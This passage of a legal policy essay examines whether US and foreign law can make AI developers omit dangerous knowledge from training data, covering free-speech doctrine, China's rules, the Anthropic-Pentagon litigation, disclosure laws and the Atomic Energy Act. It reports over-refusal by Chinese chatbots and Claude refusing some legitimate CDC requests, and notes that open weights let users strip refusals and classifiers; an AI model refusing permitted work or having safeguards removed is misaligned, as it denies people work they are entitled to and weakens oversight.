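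The developer of a closed model would also argue that a classifier is a milder way to block synthesis instructions than leaving facts out of the model. That argument is much weaker for a developer that publishes its weights, because users can run the model without the classifier.

### Exceptions for dangerous speech

The government could avoid strict scrutiny if the text fell within an exception. The most familiar comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which lets a state punish advocacy only if it is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A chemistry paper doesn't urge anyone to do anything, and months or years may pass before somebody misuses it. Salib adds that the test fits AI badly because an AI can produce dangerous output that no human intended.

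Courts have given less protection to instructions written for criminals. In 1993 a contract killer murdered three people in Maryland after studying *Hit Man*, a manual published by Paladin Press, and the victims' families sued the publisher. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), the Fourth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment did not bar the suit. Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. Few publishers would concede that, and a company training a model on chemistry journals does not intend criminals to use it.

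Congress also made intent central to 18 U.S.C. 842(p), a 1999 law on information about making explosives and weapons of mass destruction. The law covers toxic chemical weapons, and it applies to teaching as well as to distributing information. A person breaks it in either of two ways:

- They intend someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence.
- They give it to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

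The law therefore allows a library to lend a book on explosives to an ordinary reader. Congress knew how much of this information was already available, since the Justice Department had reported in 1997 that the Library of Congress held at least 50 publications substantially about making bombs. Under the same rule, a developer that trained a model on public chemistry would commit a crime only if it intended the model to be used for attacks or knew that a specific user planned one.

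Volokh calls the status of accurate information that criminals can use "a difficult and unresolved question". If courts limit liability to people who want to promote crime, AI companies will nearly always escape it. If courts allow liability for knowingly distributing such information, companies may face it on the same terms as publishers. He thinks liability for mere carelessness is unlikely.

In an earlier article, *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), Volokh was wary of tests that depend on intent, because the same words help a criminal just as much whatever their author wanted. He favored protecting most crime-facilitating speech, with a few exceptions, including one for speech that could facilitate extraordinarily serious harm. Of these exceptions, this one helps the nerve-agent law most because it might cover detailed instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands, but the Supreme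 Court hasn't adopted it.

A lawsuit over a mass shooting may test some of these limits. A widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband, and she disputes OpenAI's free-speech defense (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, October 2026). The case concerns damages for particular conversations, so a ruling for her wouldn't necessarily allow Congress to ban a category of training text.

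### How to draft a law that might survive

Congress could pursue the same aim with different wording, and the choice would affect both the law's chances in court and its usefulness.

| Draft | Main weakness in court | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| No training on any text that teaches nerve-agent synthesis | Covers lawful chemistry and ignores milder safeguards | Developers remove a great deal of text |
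| No training of a model with intent that someone use it for a violent crime | Little | Ordinary developers change nothing |
| No training until an agency approves the dataset | Resembles the licensing of speech | Depends on the agency, with delay for everyone |
| No release of open weights that give working synthesis instructions for listed agents | Still content-based, and needs evidence of uplift | Developers remove or suppress a narrow body of knowledge |

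The intent rule is the safest in court because it closely follows 842(p), but it wouldn't keep any facts out of an honest company's model. Among the drafts that would change which facts models contain, the rule on open weights has the best chance of surviving in court. It applies where refusals and classifiers fail, and it lets developers use filtering, unlearning or any other method that works. A court could also see that the rule doesn't restrict books, closed models or general chemistry.

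This draft would need less of the safety margin that worries Salib, because a tester with the weights can remove the model's refusals and check what information it contains. The law could then name a short list of agents and leave out tear gas and rat poison. Congress could reduce over-removal by punishing only developers who knew their model failed the test, and by exempting vetted laboratories working on antidotes or detection.

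The government would still have to prove that such a model adds something important to the published literature. Present evidence of this is thin for nerve agents, so a judge could strike down even this version. Careless drafting would make that more likely. Few would oppose the aim of Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the creation of fake nude images of real people, but xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. On Techdirt, Mike Masnick condemned the technology but called the law "ridiculously overbroad".

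### China's rules on training data

China already orders developers to keep unlawful content out of training data. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to use lawful sources of training data and uphold "core socialist values". In 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which set numerical requirements for these duties. A national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025.

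Under the 2024 document, a developer may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is unlawful or "unhealthy". The prohibited categories include terrorism and pornography, but also content that harms national unity or the country's honor. Suppose a news archive holds 10,000 articles and 501 fall into one of them. The share is 5.01%, so the developer must reject the whole archive, including the 9,499 articles that the rules would otherwise allow.

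The document also sets tests for the data as a whole and for the finished model:

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by human reviewers | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keywords and classifiers | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
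| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions in the test bank | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions in the test bank | At most 5% refused |

The data thresholds are too loose to remove a widely reported fact. A human-checked sample of 4,000 items can include 160 unacceptable ones and still pass. In a huge corpus, the same share could amount to far more mentions than a model may need to learn a fact. The refusal thresholds instead require the model to turn away questions even if it could answer them.

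In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's refused 32%, compared with less than 3% for OpenAI's and Meta's. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. Barthold cites a July 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, in which Chinese models failed 60% of the time on pro-China claims.

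Neither study isolates the effect of the training-data rules, since developers also shape answers after pretraining and filter them outside the model. Pan and Xu found larger differences between Chinese and foreign models than between the same model's answers in Chinese and English. If missing Chinese-language text were the main cause, switching to English should have helped more. Much of the measured effect therefore probably comes from refusals or deliberate shaping of answers rather than from facts left out of the training data. Mark and Scher give the example of DeepSeek R1, which responds to questions about the Tiananmen Square protests by asking to "talk about something else".

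An American law that copied China's political categories would almost certainly fail, because it would suppress particular viewpoints. The nerve-agent law is far narrower, and a developer could challenge an official's reading of it before an independent judge. The law would also leave the omitted papers in libraries and online. China restricts much of the same political material in print and on the web, so a reader who can't get an answer from a chatbot may have no lawful place to find one.

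## When a company leaves facts out, by choice or under pressure

An American company that decides on its own to leave nerve-agent chemistry out of a model does not violate anyone's First Amendment rights. The amendment restricts governments, so under the state-action doctrine, a free-speech claim works only against the state or someone exercising its power. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the private operator of New York's public-access television channels had suspended two producers, who sued. The Supreme Court ruled that the operator was not a state actor, although the city had chosen it to run the channels. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit ruled that YouTube was not a state actor either, despite its enormous audience.

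The Constitution may protect the omission if Barthold is right that choosing training data is an editorial decision. Brown (2026), in *A First Amendment Right Not To Use AI for Evil?*, quotes the law professor Jess Miers, who agrees with Barthold. If courts accept this view, a state would have to justify ordering a company to put virology back into its training data, just as it would have to justify ordering its removal.

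The editorial argument applies better to some omissions than to others. A company that explains why it leaves out nerve agents is expressing a view about what is safe to teach. But when the *Deep Ignorance* filter dropped a news report on oil prices because it discussed Omicron, nobody had made a judgment about the report. A court might protect the mistake anyway, since it would otherwise have to inspect a company's filters and decide which exclusions reflected enough judgment.

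### A few companies and most readers

If nobody can overrule these choices, a few companies may decide what most people can easily learn. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), defenders of a Florida law made a similar argument that a few newspaper owners controlled what the public read. The law gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that attacked them. The Supreme Court took the concern seriously but struck down the law, because the state can't tell editors what to print, even to counter concentrated ownership.

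Barthold also warns that people who want the state to step in because AI companies are too important must accept that their political opponents will one day run the state and hold this power. This is a reason to distrust state intervention, but it doesn't show that readers lose nothing when a company leaves facts out.

Competition may limit what readers lose. A reader can try another company's model, or download an open-weight one and supply the missing papers. Suppose each of five leading models has a 30% chance of lacking a given fact. If the companies choose independently, the chance that all five lack it is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.24%. If they all use the same filter, the chance is 30%. Companies that fear the same lawsuits and follow the same official guidance will probably omit similar facts, so the actual chance should be between these two figures.

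Attackers can switch to rival models too. A developer therefore can't easily claim both that rival models keep readers informed and that its own omission stops attackers. It would need to show that switching takes skill or effort that most honest readers can manage and most attackers can't.

Antitrust law offers a remedy that doesn't dictate content. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't shield news organizations from antitrust law. If AI companies agreed to omit the same facts, their agreement could raise antitrust questions that separate decisions would not, even though a joint omission would do more to stop an attacker.

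### When a request becomes censorship

Officials can get a company to leave material out without passing a law. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from objectionable reading. The commission couldn't ban a book or fine anyone, but it sent distributors lists of titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done about the listed books. One wholesaler stopped ordering them and returned its unsold copies, so adults lost access to them as well.

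In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court treated officials' thinly veiled threats to a book wholesaler as state censorship, even though a private business had removed the books. The state said the wholesaler had acted voluntarily, but the Court observed that people "do not lightly disregard" such threats.

The Court applied the principle again in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, had allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easier on unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups, especially the National Rifle Association. The Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize and persuade, but they may not use their power to make a private company suppress speech. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, judges consider the official's tone and authority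 over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

By this test, a health official who publicly urges AI companies to leave out certain virus papers is only persuading them. If an official who controls a company's export licenses made the same request and mentioned its pending applications, that would look like coercion.

Proving coercion would be difficult. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users sued federal officials for allegedly pressuring companies to restrict their posts. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they hadn't shown that the officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were responsible. Readers of an AI model's answers would face a similar problem, because AI companies have their own reasons to omit weapons information. Readers also usually don't know that anything is missing. The developer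 would be a better plaintiff, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to comply.

### Liability that empties the shelves

A government can also encourage companies to leave facts out by making them liable for what they carry, as Los Angeles did to the bookseller in *Smith v. California*. The Supreme Court held that such laws had to require that the bookseller have some knowledge of a book's contents, because otherwise booksellers might stop selling lawful books too. It did not settle how much knowledge was required. Barthold thinks the same reasoning applies when a vague legal duty pushes an AI company to restrict the information the public can get from its model.

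The effect on a training filter can be calculated. Let p be the probability that a document is hazardous, L the developer's loss from keeping a hazardous document, and V its loss from dropping a harmless one. The developer saves money by removing the document when

p × L > (1 − p) × V, which is the same as p > V / (V + L).

If L is 94 times V, the developer removes any document with more than about a 1.05% chance of being hazardous, which is roughly the cutoff in *Deep Ignorance*. If a new law makes L ten times larger, the cutoff falls to about 0.11%, and the developer removes many more harmless documents. V counts only the developer's own loss, but most of the harm from a missing medical paper falls on patients and students, so even a developer that calculates correctly will remove too much.

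A knowledge requirement would reduce liability for honest mistakes, but it could also reward a developer for not checking its training data. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of web pages the way a bookseller can read a suspicious book, so a law for AI would need to say what checks count as reasonable.

### *Anthropic v. Department of War*

In 2026 the US government punished an AI company in a dispute over how the military could use its model. The case concerns restrictions on use, not missing facts, but it tests how far the government can go to change what a developer offers. The account below follows Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

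The Defense Department (now calling itself the Department of War) had used Anthropic's Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

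Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that Anthropic sued in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, could review one of the designations.

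Anthropic's main free-speech argument was that the government had retaliated against it. Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked the measures. It didn't require the department to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on its free-speech claim and most of the others, and permanently barred enforcement, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported. Lin cited *Vullo* to reject the government's argument that a contract dispute involved no speech. She noted that the restrictions had been in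 place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. The department began to talk of supply-chain risk only after the disagreement became public, and in its own memorandum it complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The D.C. Circuit took a different view of the designation before it, which rested on a broader 2018 law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the court ruled for the government on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports a 2–1 vote. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential.

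This latest ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

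### Orders to put something in

Both courts accept that the government can buy a different model. They disagree mainly about why the government punished Anthropic. Neither ruling depended on whether training a model is speech, so the case leaves open whether Congress could order every developer to include a subject, such as all published virology.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law could still cover omissions. As Bot Mutiny describes that reading, a supply-chain risk includes the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, whatever their motive. A developer that filters virology out of a model and sells the model to the military has arguably done that. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the law covers only subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, the law would not cover a filter that the developer disclosed.

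An agency could reasonably object to such a filter. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. According to Lin's order, Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A developer can relax refusals for a trusted customer, but if it had filtered the science out of the training data, it would have to supply the missing papers separately or train another model.

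If an order applied to everyone, the developer's best precedent might be *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), which held that Colorado couldn't make a designer create wedding websites with a message she rejected. Özden applies this ruling to Claude in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*. Anthropic writes a long statement of values, which it calls a constitution, and uses it in training. Özden argues that forcing the company to rewrite the document and retrain the model would compel it to create an expressive work. A court could accept this argument without treating the model's answers as Anthropic's speech.

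Özden assumes that Anthropic could satisfy the Pentagon only by rewriting the constitution, which is doubtful because Lin found that the restrictions on military use were purely contractual. Özden's argument is also weaker for facts than for values, since a company expresses less of its beliefs by adding a chemistry archive than by rewriting its moral principles. But a company that omitted the archive because it thought the contents too dangerous could reply that the order overrides that judgment.

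Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whom Brown also quotes, warns against treating everything an AI does as speech, because the government could then hardly regulate large parts of the economy. Özden accepts part of this concern and suggests that lawmakers regulate what a machine does rather than the values its maker teaches it. Similarly, a law on missing facts could require a developer to give users access to published virology through its product. The developer could comply by providing a search tool, without changing its training data, although a court might still ask why the state had singled out virology.

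### The government as buyer and tester

A purchasing rule can influence models without binding every developer. In July 2025 President Trump issued an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the second, models must not favor what the order calls ideological dogmas, including diversity, equity and inclusion. Barthold thinks that the order "just might be constitutional" because it covers only models the government uses, but that applying the same rule to all models would plainly be unconstitutional.

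The order doesn't ask developers to remove any document. But training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a company might adjust the training data for all its customers to avoid losing federal sales. The truth-seeking principle could favor keeping documents in, because a model trained without published science will answer some factual questions badly.

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to create a classified test for advanced hacking abilities in AI models and a voluntary framework for developers of models that have them. Participating companies can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

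The framework doesn't direct companies to filter their data, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says participants may face more probing questions about it. A question such as "Why did you train on these exploits?" is harmless from a researcher, but a company can take it as an instruction when it comes from an agency with power over the company. EFF, a digital-rights group, points out that the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models while other developers faced only the voluntary system. Under *Bantam Books*, calling the framework voluntary would not be enough to make it lawful for officials to use that sort of power to get data removed.

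### Europe's code of practice

The European Union encourages omission more openly. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. A company that doesn't follow the Code must show compliance some other way, and the European Commission can fine companies that violate the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

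The code's safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as cyberattacks. Its examples of safety measures include filtering and cleaning training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training models to refuse, and releasing them in stages. Because these are only examples, a developer can choose refusals and classifiers instead of filtering. But the code also says that safeguards should withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. Refusals hold up poorly against such attacks once the weights are public, so the code gives open-weight developers the strongest reason to filter.

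There is little evidence that filtering works at that scale. Training each *Deep Ignorance* model took only around 1/318 of the operations in the EU threshold. A developer might reasonably filter anyway and describe it as one of several precautions, but it couldn't cite those experiments as proof that filtering works on a model large enough to fall under the rule.

### What developers must disclose

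Readers could judge omissions better if developers had to disclose them. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) says the summary must cover the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. The summary must also state whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose.

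Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law unconstitutionally compels speech. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, and xAI appealed. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare products, and he applied an intermediate test of whether the law demands more than it needs to. He said xAI might still win later.

The test matters for any law on omissions. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a California law that made online services report the risks their products posed to children. The Ninth Circuit blocked it, partly because companies had to give opinions about which content was harmful. A law requiring companies to list the "dangerous knowledge" left out of a model could fail for the same reason. Requiring them to state what share of documents a filter removed should be easier to defend, because that share is a matter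 of fact.

The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training content using an official template. The template covers the main sources, copyright opt-outs and steps to remove illegal content. Published virology papers are legal, so a developer can remove thousands of them and complete the summary without mentioning it. Developers must also keep technical documentation that covers filtering methods, but they provide this to regulators on request, not to the public.

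In Congress, the proposed AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set disclosure rules for the data behind high-impact models.

| Rule | What it reveals about omissions | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why | The public |
| EU training summary | Steps to remove illegal content and respect copyright opt-outs | The public |
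| EU technical documentation | How the developer filtered the data | Regulators, on request |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (proposed) | Depends on the FTC's rules | Depends on the FTC's rules |

None of the rules now in force requires a developer to publish a list of what it left out. AB 2013 comes closest, but a developer could probably comply by writing that it "filtered data for safety", which would not help a doctor decide whether to trust the model on lung infections.

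### Would a list of omissions be dangerous?

A list of what a company left out is more dangerous the more detail it gives. A notice that a model lacks detailed methods for growing certain viruses would help an attacker very little, since governments already publish lists of the pathogens they control. With the notice, honest users would know when to look elsewhere.

A list of the removed documents would be riskier, because anyone trying to restore what the filter took out could use it as a reading list. A list produced by a filter as crude as the word list in *Deep Ignorance* would be less useful to them, since most of the documents on it would probably be harmless. Publishing a classifier's scores as well would let an attacker sort the list and start with the highest-scoring documents.

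A lookup service could tell authors whether a filter had removed their paper without revealing the rest of the list. But someone could submit thousands of titles and reconstruct part of the list, so the service would need to limit requests or verify authorship. Outside auditors could inspect the full list in confidence and publish the filter's error rate by subject. A doctor could then learn that the filter had removed many harmless papers on lung infections without seeing the list.

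## Secrecy and export law for information that is already public

A list of the papers a filter removed would contain no secrets, but compiling it could still help an attacker. US courts have dealt with people who collect public facts for hostile purposes since the 1940s. The usual rule is that anyone may use information that is already public. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons, and two Princeton researchers argue that this exception may already cover some AI models.

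### Spies and published facts

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give a foreign country information about national defense with "intent or reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or help another nation. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of a Soviet agent and the naval investigator who had sold him the contents of more than fifty intelligence reports. The two men argued that the law was so broad that it could criminalize sending an innocuous report on crop yields abroad. The Court replied that the law requires bad faith, and that when Congress or the military has published a report, a person who passes it on will in all likelihood have no reasonable intent to help a foreign government.

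In 1940, a former Ford manager named Heine sent Volkswagen reports on American aircraft production, which a jury could conclude were really for the German government. He took his facts from magazines, technical catalogues, letters from manufacturers and conversations at the New York World's Fair, and mailed the reports to addresses in New York and Lima for forwarding. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed his espionage conviction but upheld another for failing to register as a foreign agent. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that if it is lawful to spread information within the United States, it is lawful to send it abroad. Heine had made the facts easier to use by condensing and arranging them, but Hand held that only the substance of the information mattered under the law.

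A model trained on public text also turns scattered facts into a convenient form, so Hand's reasoning would help a developer accused of aiding a foreign power. But Hand was interpreting a statute, and Congress could pass a stricter one. He also reasoned that public authorities had consented to the information's spread because they had not asked the manufacturers to keep it to themselves. Officials who had asked AI companies to leave certain papers out of training data could say they had given no such consent.

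### Exclusions in the export rules

Export rules treat published information much as Hand did. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Published* provision, the controls on commercial and dual-use goods don't apply to unclassified technology or software that the public can get and freely pass on. Posting it on an open website is enough, and so is sending a paper or a "computer-readable dataset" to a journal with the intent that it become public. The arms-export rules get a similar result through the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical data* provision, whose definition of controlled information leaves out public-domain information and the general science that schools and universities teach.

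Because export rules exclude published information, a company can give published engineering papers to foreign employees, or train a model on them, without an export license for the papers. The exclusion may not cover the model's output. If a model draws on several papers to design a new missile component, nobody has published that design, and an agency could treat it as new technical data.

The commercial export rules still control some encryption software and certain gun-making files after publication. A file posted online remains controlled if a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use it directly to produce a firearm or its frame, while a published book on gun design is not controlled. The gun rule therefore depends on how much work a file saves its user. Models that only repeat public facts can also save users work, which is the main reason to worry about them.

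The gun exception doesn't cover model weights, because nobody can feed them into a machine tool to make a weapon. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* explains that most software released as open source counts as published and falls outside the commercial export rules. Weights that anyone can download probably do too. However, the exclusion for published material covers only unclassified information, so it doesn't apply to nuclear secrets.

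### Secret from birth

Most government secrets are secret because an official classified them. Nuclear weapons information needs no such decision under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and replaced in 1954. The Act's Restricted Data category covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data.

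As Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Restricted Data is "born classified", even if a private citizen works it out without government help. The Act doesn't forbid people to create Restricted Data, but they may not give it to anyone who lacks authorization, and they might not be allowed to keep it themselves.

Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* provision, the penalty for disclosing Restricted Data depends on the person's state of mind. Someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life, while someone who only has "reason to believe" that the data will be used for either purpose faces up to ten years.

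Officials have usually relied on requests. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

Since 1998 the government has followed a more formal procedure, in which the energy secretary or deputy secretary must personally decide in writing whether privately generated information is Restricted Data. *Can information generated by private entities*, a provision of the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires a public notice, which need not reveal any details. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a method of separating isotopes with lasers. But Quist points out that the Act itself makes information Restricted Data and gives officials only the power to declassify it. So even without a written decision, a developer can't be sure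 that its model is free of Restricted Data.

### The H-bomb article

The government has gone to court only once to stop an unwilling private party from publishing Restricted Data. The case concerned an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, in which the freelance writer Howard Morland set out to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents. He combined published material with what he learned from interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees. His editors wanted to show that official secrecy was ineffective and kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons.

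On February 27, 1979, the magazine sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the editor, Erwin Knoll, said he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's limited background could have found such an important secret so easily. The magazine refused the offer, and the government sued on March 8.

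The editors argued that any diligent person could find the same information. The government answered that some of it had never been public, and that even public facts could become dangerous in combination. It objected to the article's account of concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". This is the compilation argument, which holds that a collection of facts can be secret even if each fact is public. Bethe, whose own article the commission had cut in 1950, supported the government in a sworn statement.

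Judge Robert Warren ruled for the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he didn't think it would let anyone build one in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many skilled people. As an example of a blind alley, he described how French physicists in the late 1930s left a basic feature of chain reactions out of an equation, and how other physicists took about a year to notice. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in recognizing which facts mattered.

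Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but the error could be corrected later. Wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists, which had warned that similar cases could arise over other technologies such as recombinant DNA, had suggested mediation. Warren offered it, but the parties did not agree, and he issued an injunction.

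The injunction lasted about six months. The government dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere, and the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1, 1979 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*). The magazine published Morland's article in November.

Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions on classification. The precedent is weak because it came from a single trial judge at a preliminary stage and no appeals court reviewed it. It also supports the compilation argument less than people often suppose. Warren found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public and that no published source correctly described the American design, so he didn't have to decide whether the government could suppress an article made up entirely of public facts.

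### Could a model be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Atomic Energy Act could apply to AI models. If a model pieces together bomb instructions from public sources, they think there is a high chance that a court would hold someone liable for communicating Restricted Data. For a closed model, only the answer might be secret, because the developer can filter it. For an open-weight model, the weights might be secret from the moment training encoded the information, if the public could retrieve it.

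If they are right, this may be the only area where US law already pushes developers to leave public knowledge out of a model, because publishing weights that contain Restricted Data could be a crime.

**Intent.** Zhang and Henderson note that Judge Warren, having found the article dangerous, seemed to assume the editors had "reason to believe" it would cause injury. They think a court could treat AI developers the same way, especially those that have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their own models. But the Atomic Energy Act requires reason to believe that particular data "will be utilized" for harm, and a general warning about future models is weak evidence of that. In *Gorin*, the Supreme Court read almost identical words in the Espionage Act as requiring bad faith. Officials had also twice told the editors of *The Progressive* that their article contained Restricted Data. A developer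 that has received no such specific warning is in a better position.

This discourages developers from asking the government to test their models. A company that asks may learn that its model reveals nuclear secrets, and would then have reason to believe that releasing the weights would cause harm, while one that never asks can more easily plead ignorance. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a regular process for testing, which would help smaller developers that have no contacts in Washington.

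Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the weights attributable to nuclear information would be secret. This distinction is hard to apply because no single weight stores a fact. A court would have to treat the whole model as secret or look only at the information people can get out of it.

Suppose a model gives a correct bomb design in one answer out of a hundred and plausible but wrong designs in the rest. A government physicist could retrieve the secret by recognizing the correct design, but a novice wouldn't know which answer to trust and may learn very little. Warren emphasized that the public literature suggested several possible designs but never identified the right one. On his reasoning, a model that can't identify it either might reveal no more than the literature did. The government also couldn't easily prove its case in public, because confirming which answer was correct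 would reveal the secret.

Leaving nuclear weapons text out of the training data would make a model less likely to reproduce the crucial facts, but the developer wouldn't know exactly what to remove because the government can't publish a list of those facts. A capable model might also work some of them out from ordinary physics, which no developer would want to omit.

**Free speech.** Later rulings make it harder to rely on Warren's opinion. Three months after he issued the injunction, the Supreme Court decided *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), a case about newspapers that had named a juvenile suspect. The Court held that a state can't punish a newspaper for publishing truthful information of public significance that it obtained lawfully, unless the state has a need "of the highest order". Preventing nuclear war is surely such a need, but the government would still have to show that punishing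 the publication serves it, which would be difficult if the same facts were already in print.

Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as the obvious model for a law that classifies AI research, but they expect courts to treat such a law as a classic prior restraint and apply the test from the Pentagon Papers case. Judge Warren thought that helping another country get a hydrogen bomb sooner met this test, even though the country would still need years of work and a large industry. Another judge could easily disagree, though one who followed *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* might agree with him.

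Zhang and Henderson's argument is most convincing for an open-weight model that reliably gives a correct design detail found in no single publication. It is much less convincing for a model that repeats a physics textbook, because the government would have to explain why it allows the textbook. Zhang and Henderson also have doubts about this kind of law. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments may do better to concentrate on later steps than on controlling information.

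### A classifier for nuclear questions

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for blocking nuclear weapons questions without removing any knowledge from its models. It built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude for dangerous answers, and the agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list so that people outside the government could see it.

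Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures reveal the makeup of the test. If h is the share of harmful prompts, the errors are the 5.2% of harmful prompts that it missed, so

0.052 × h = 1 − 0.962, which gives h ≈ 0.73.

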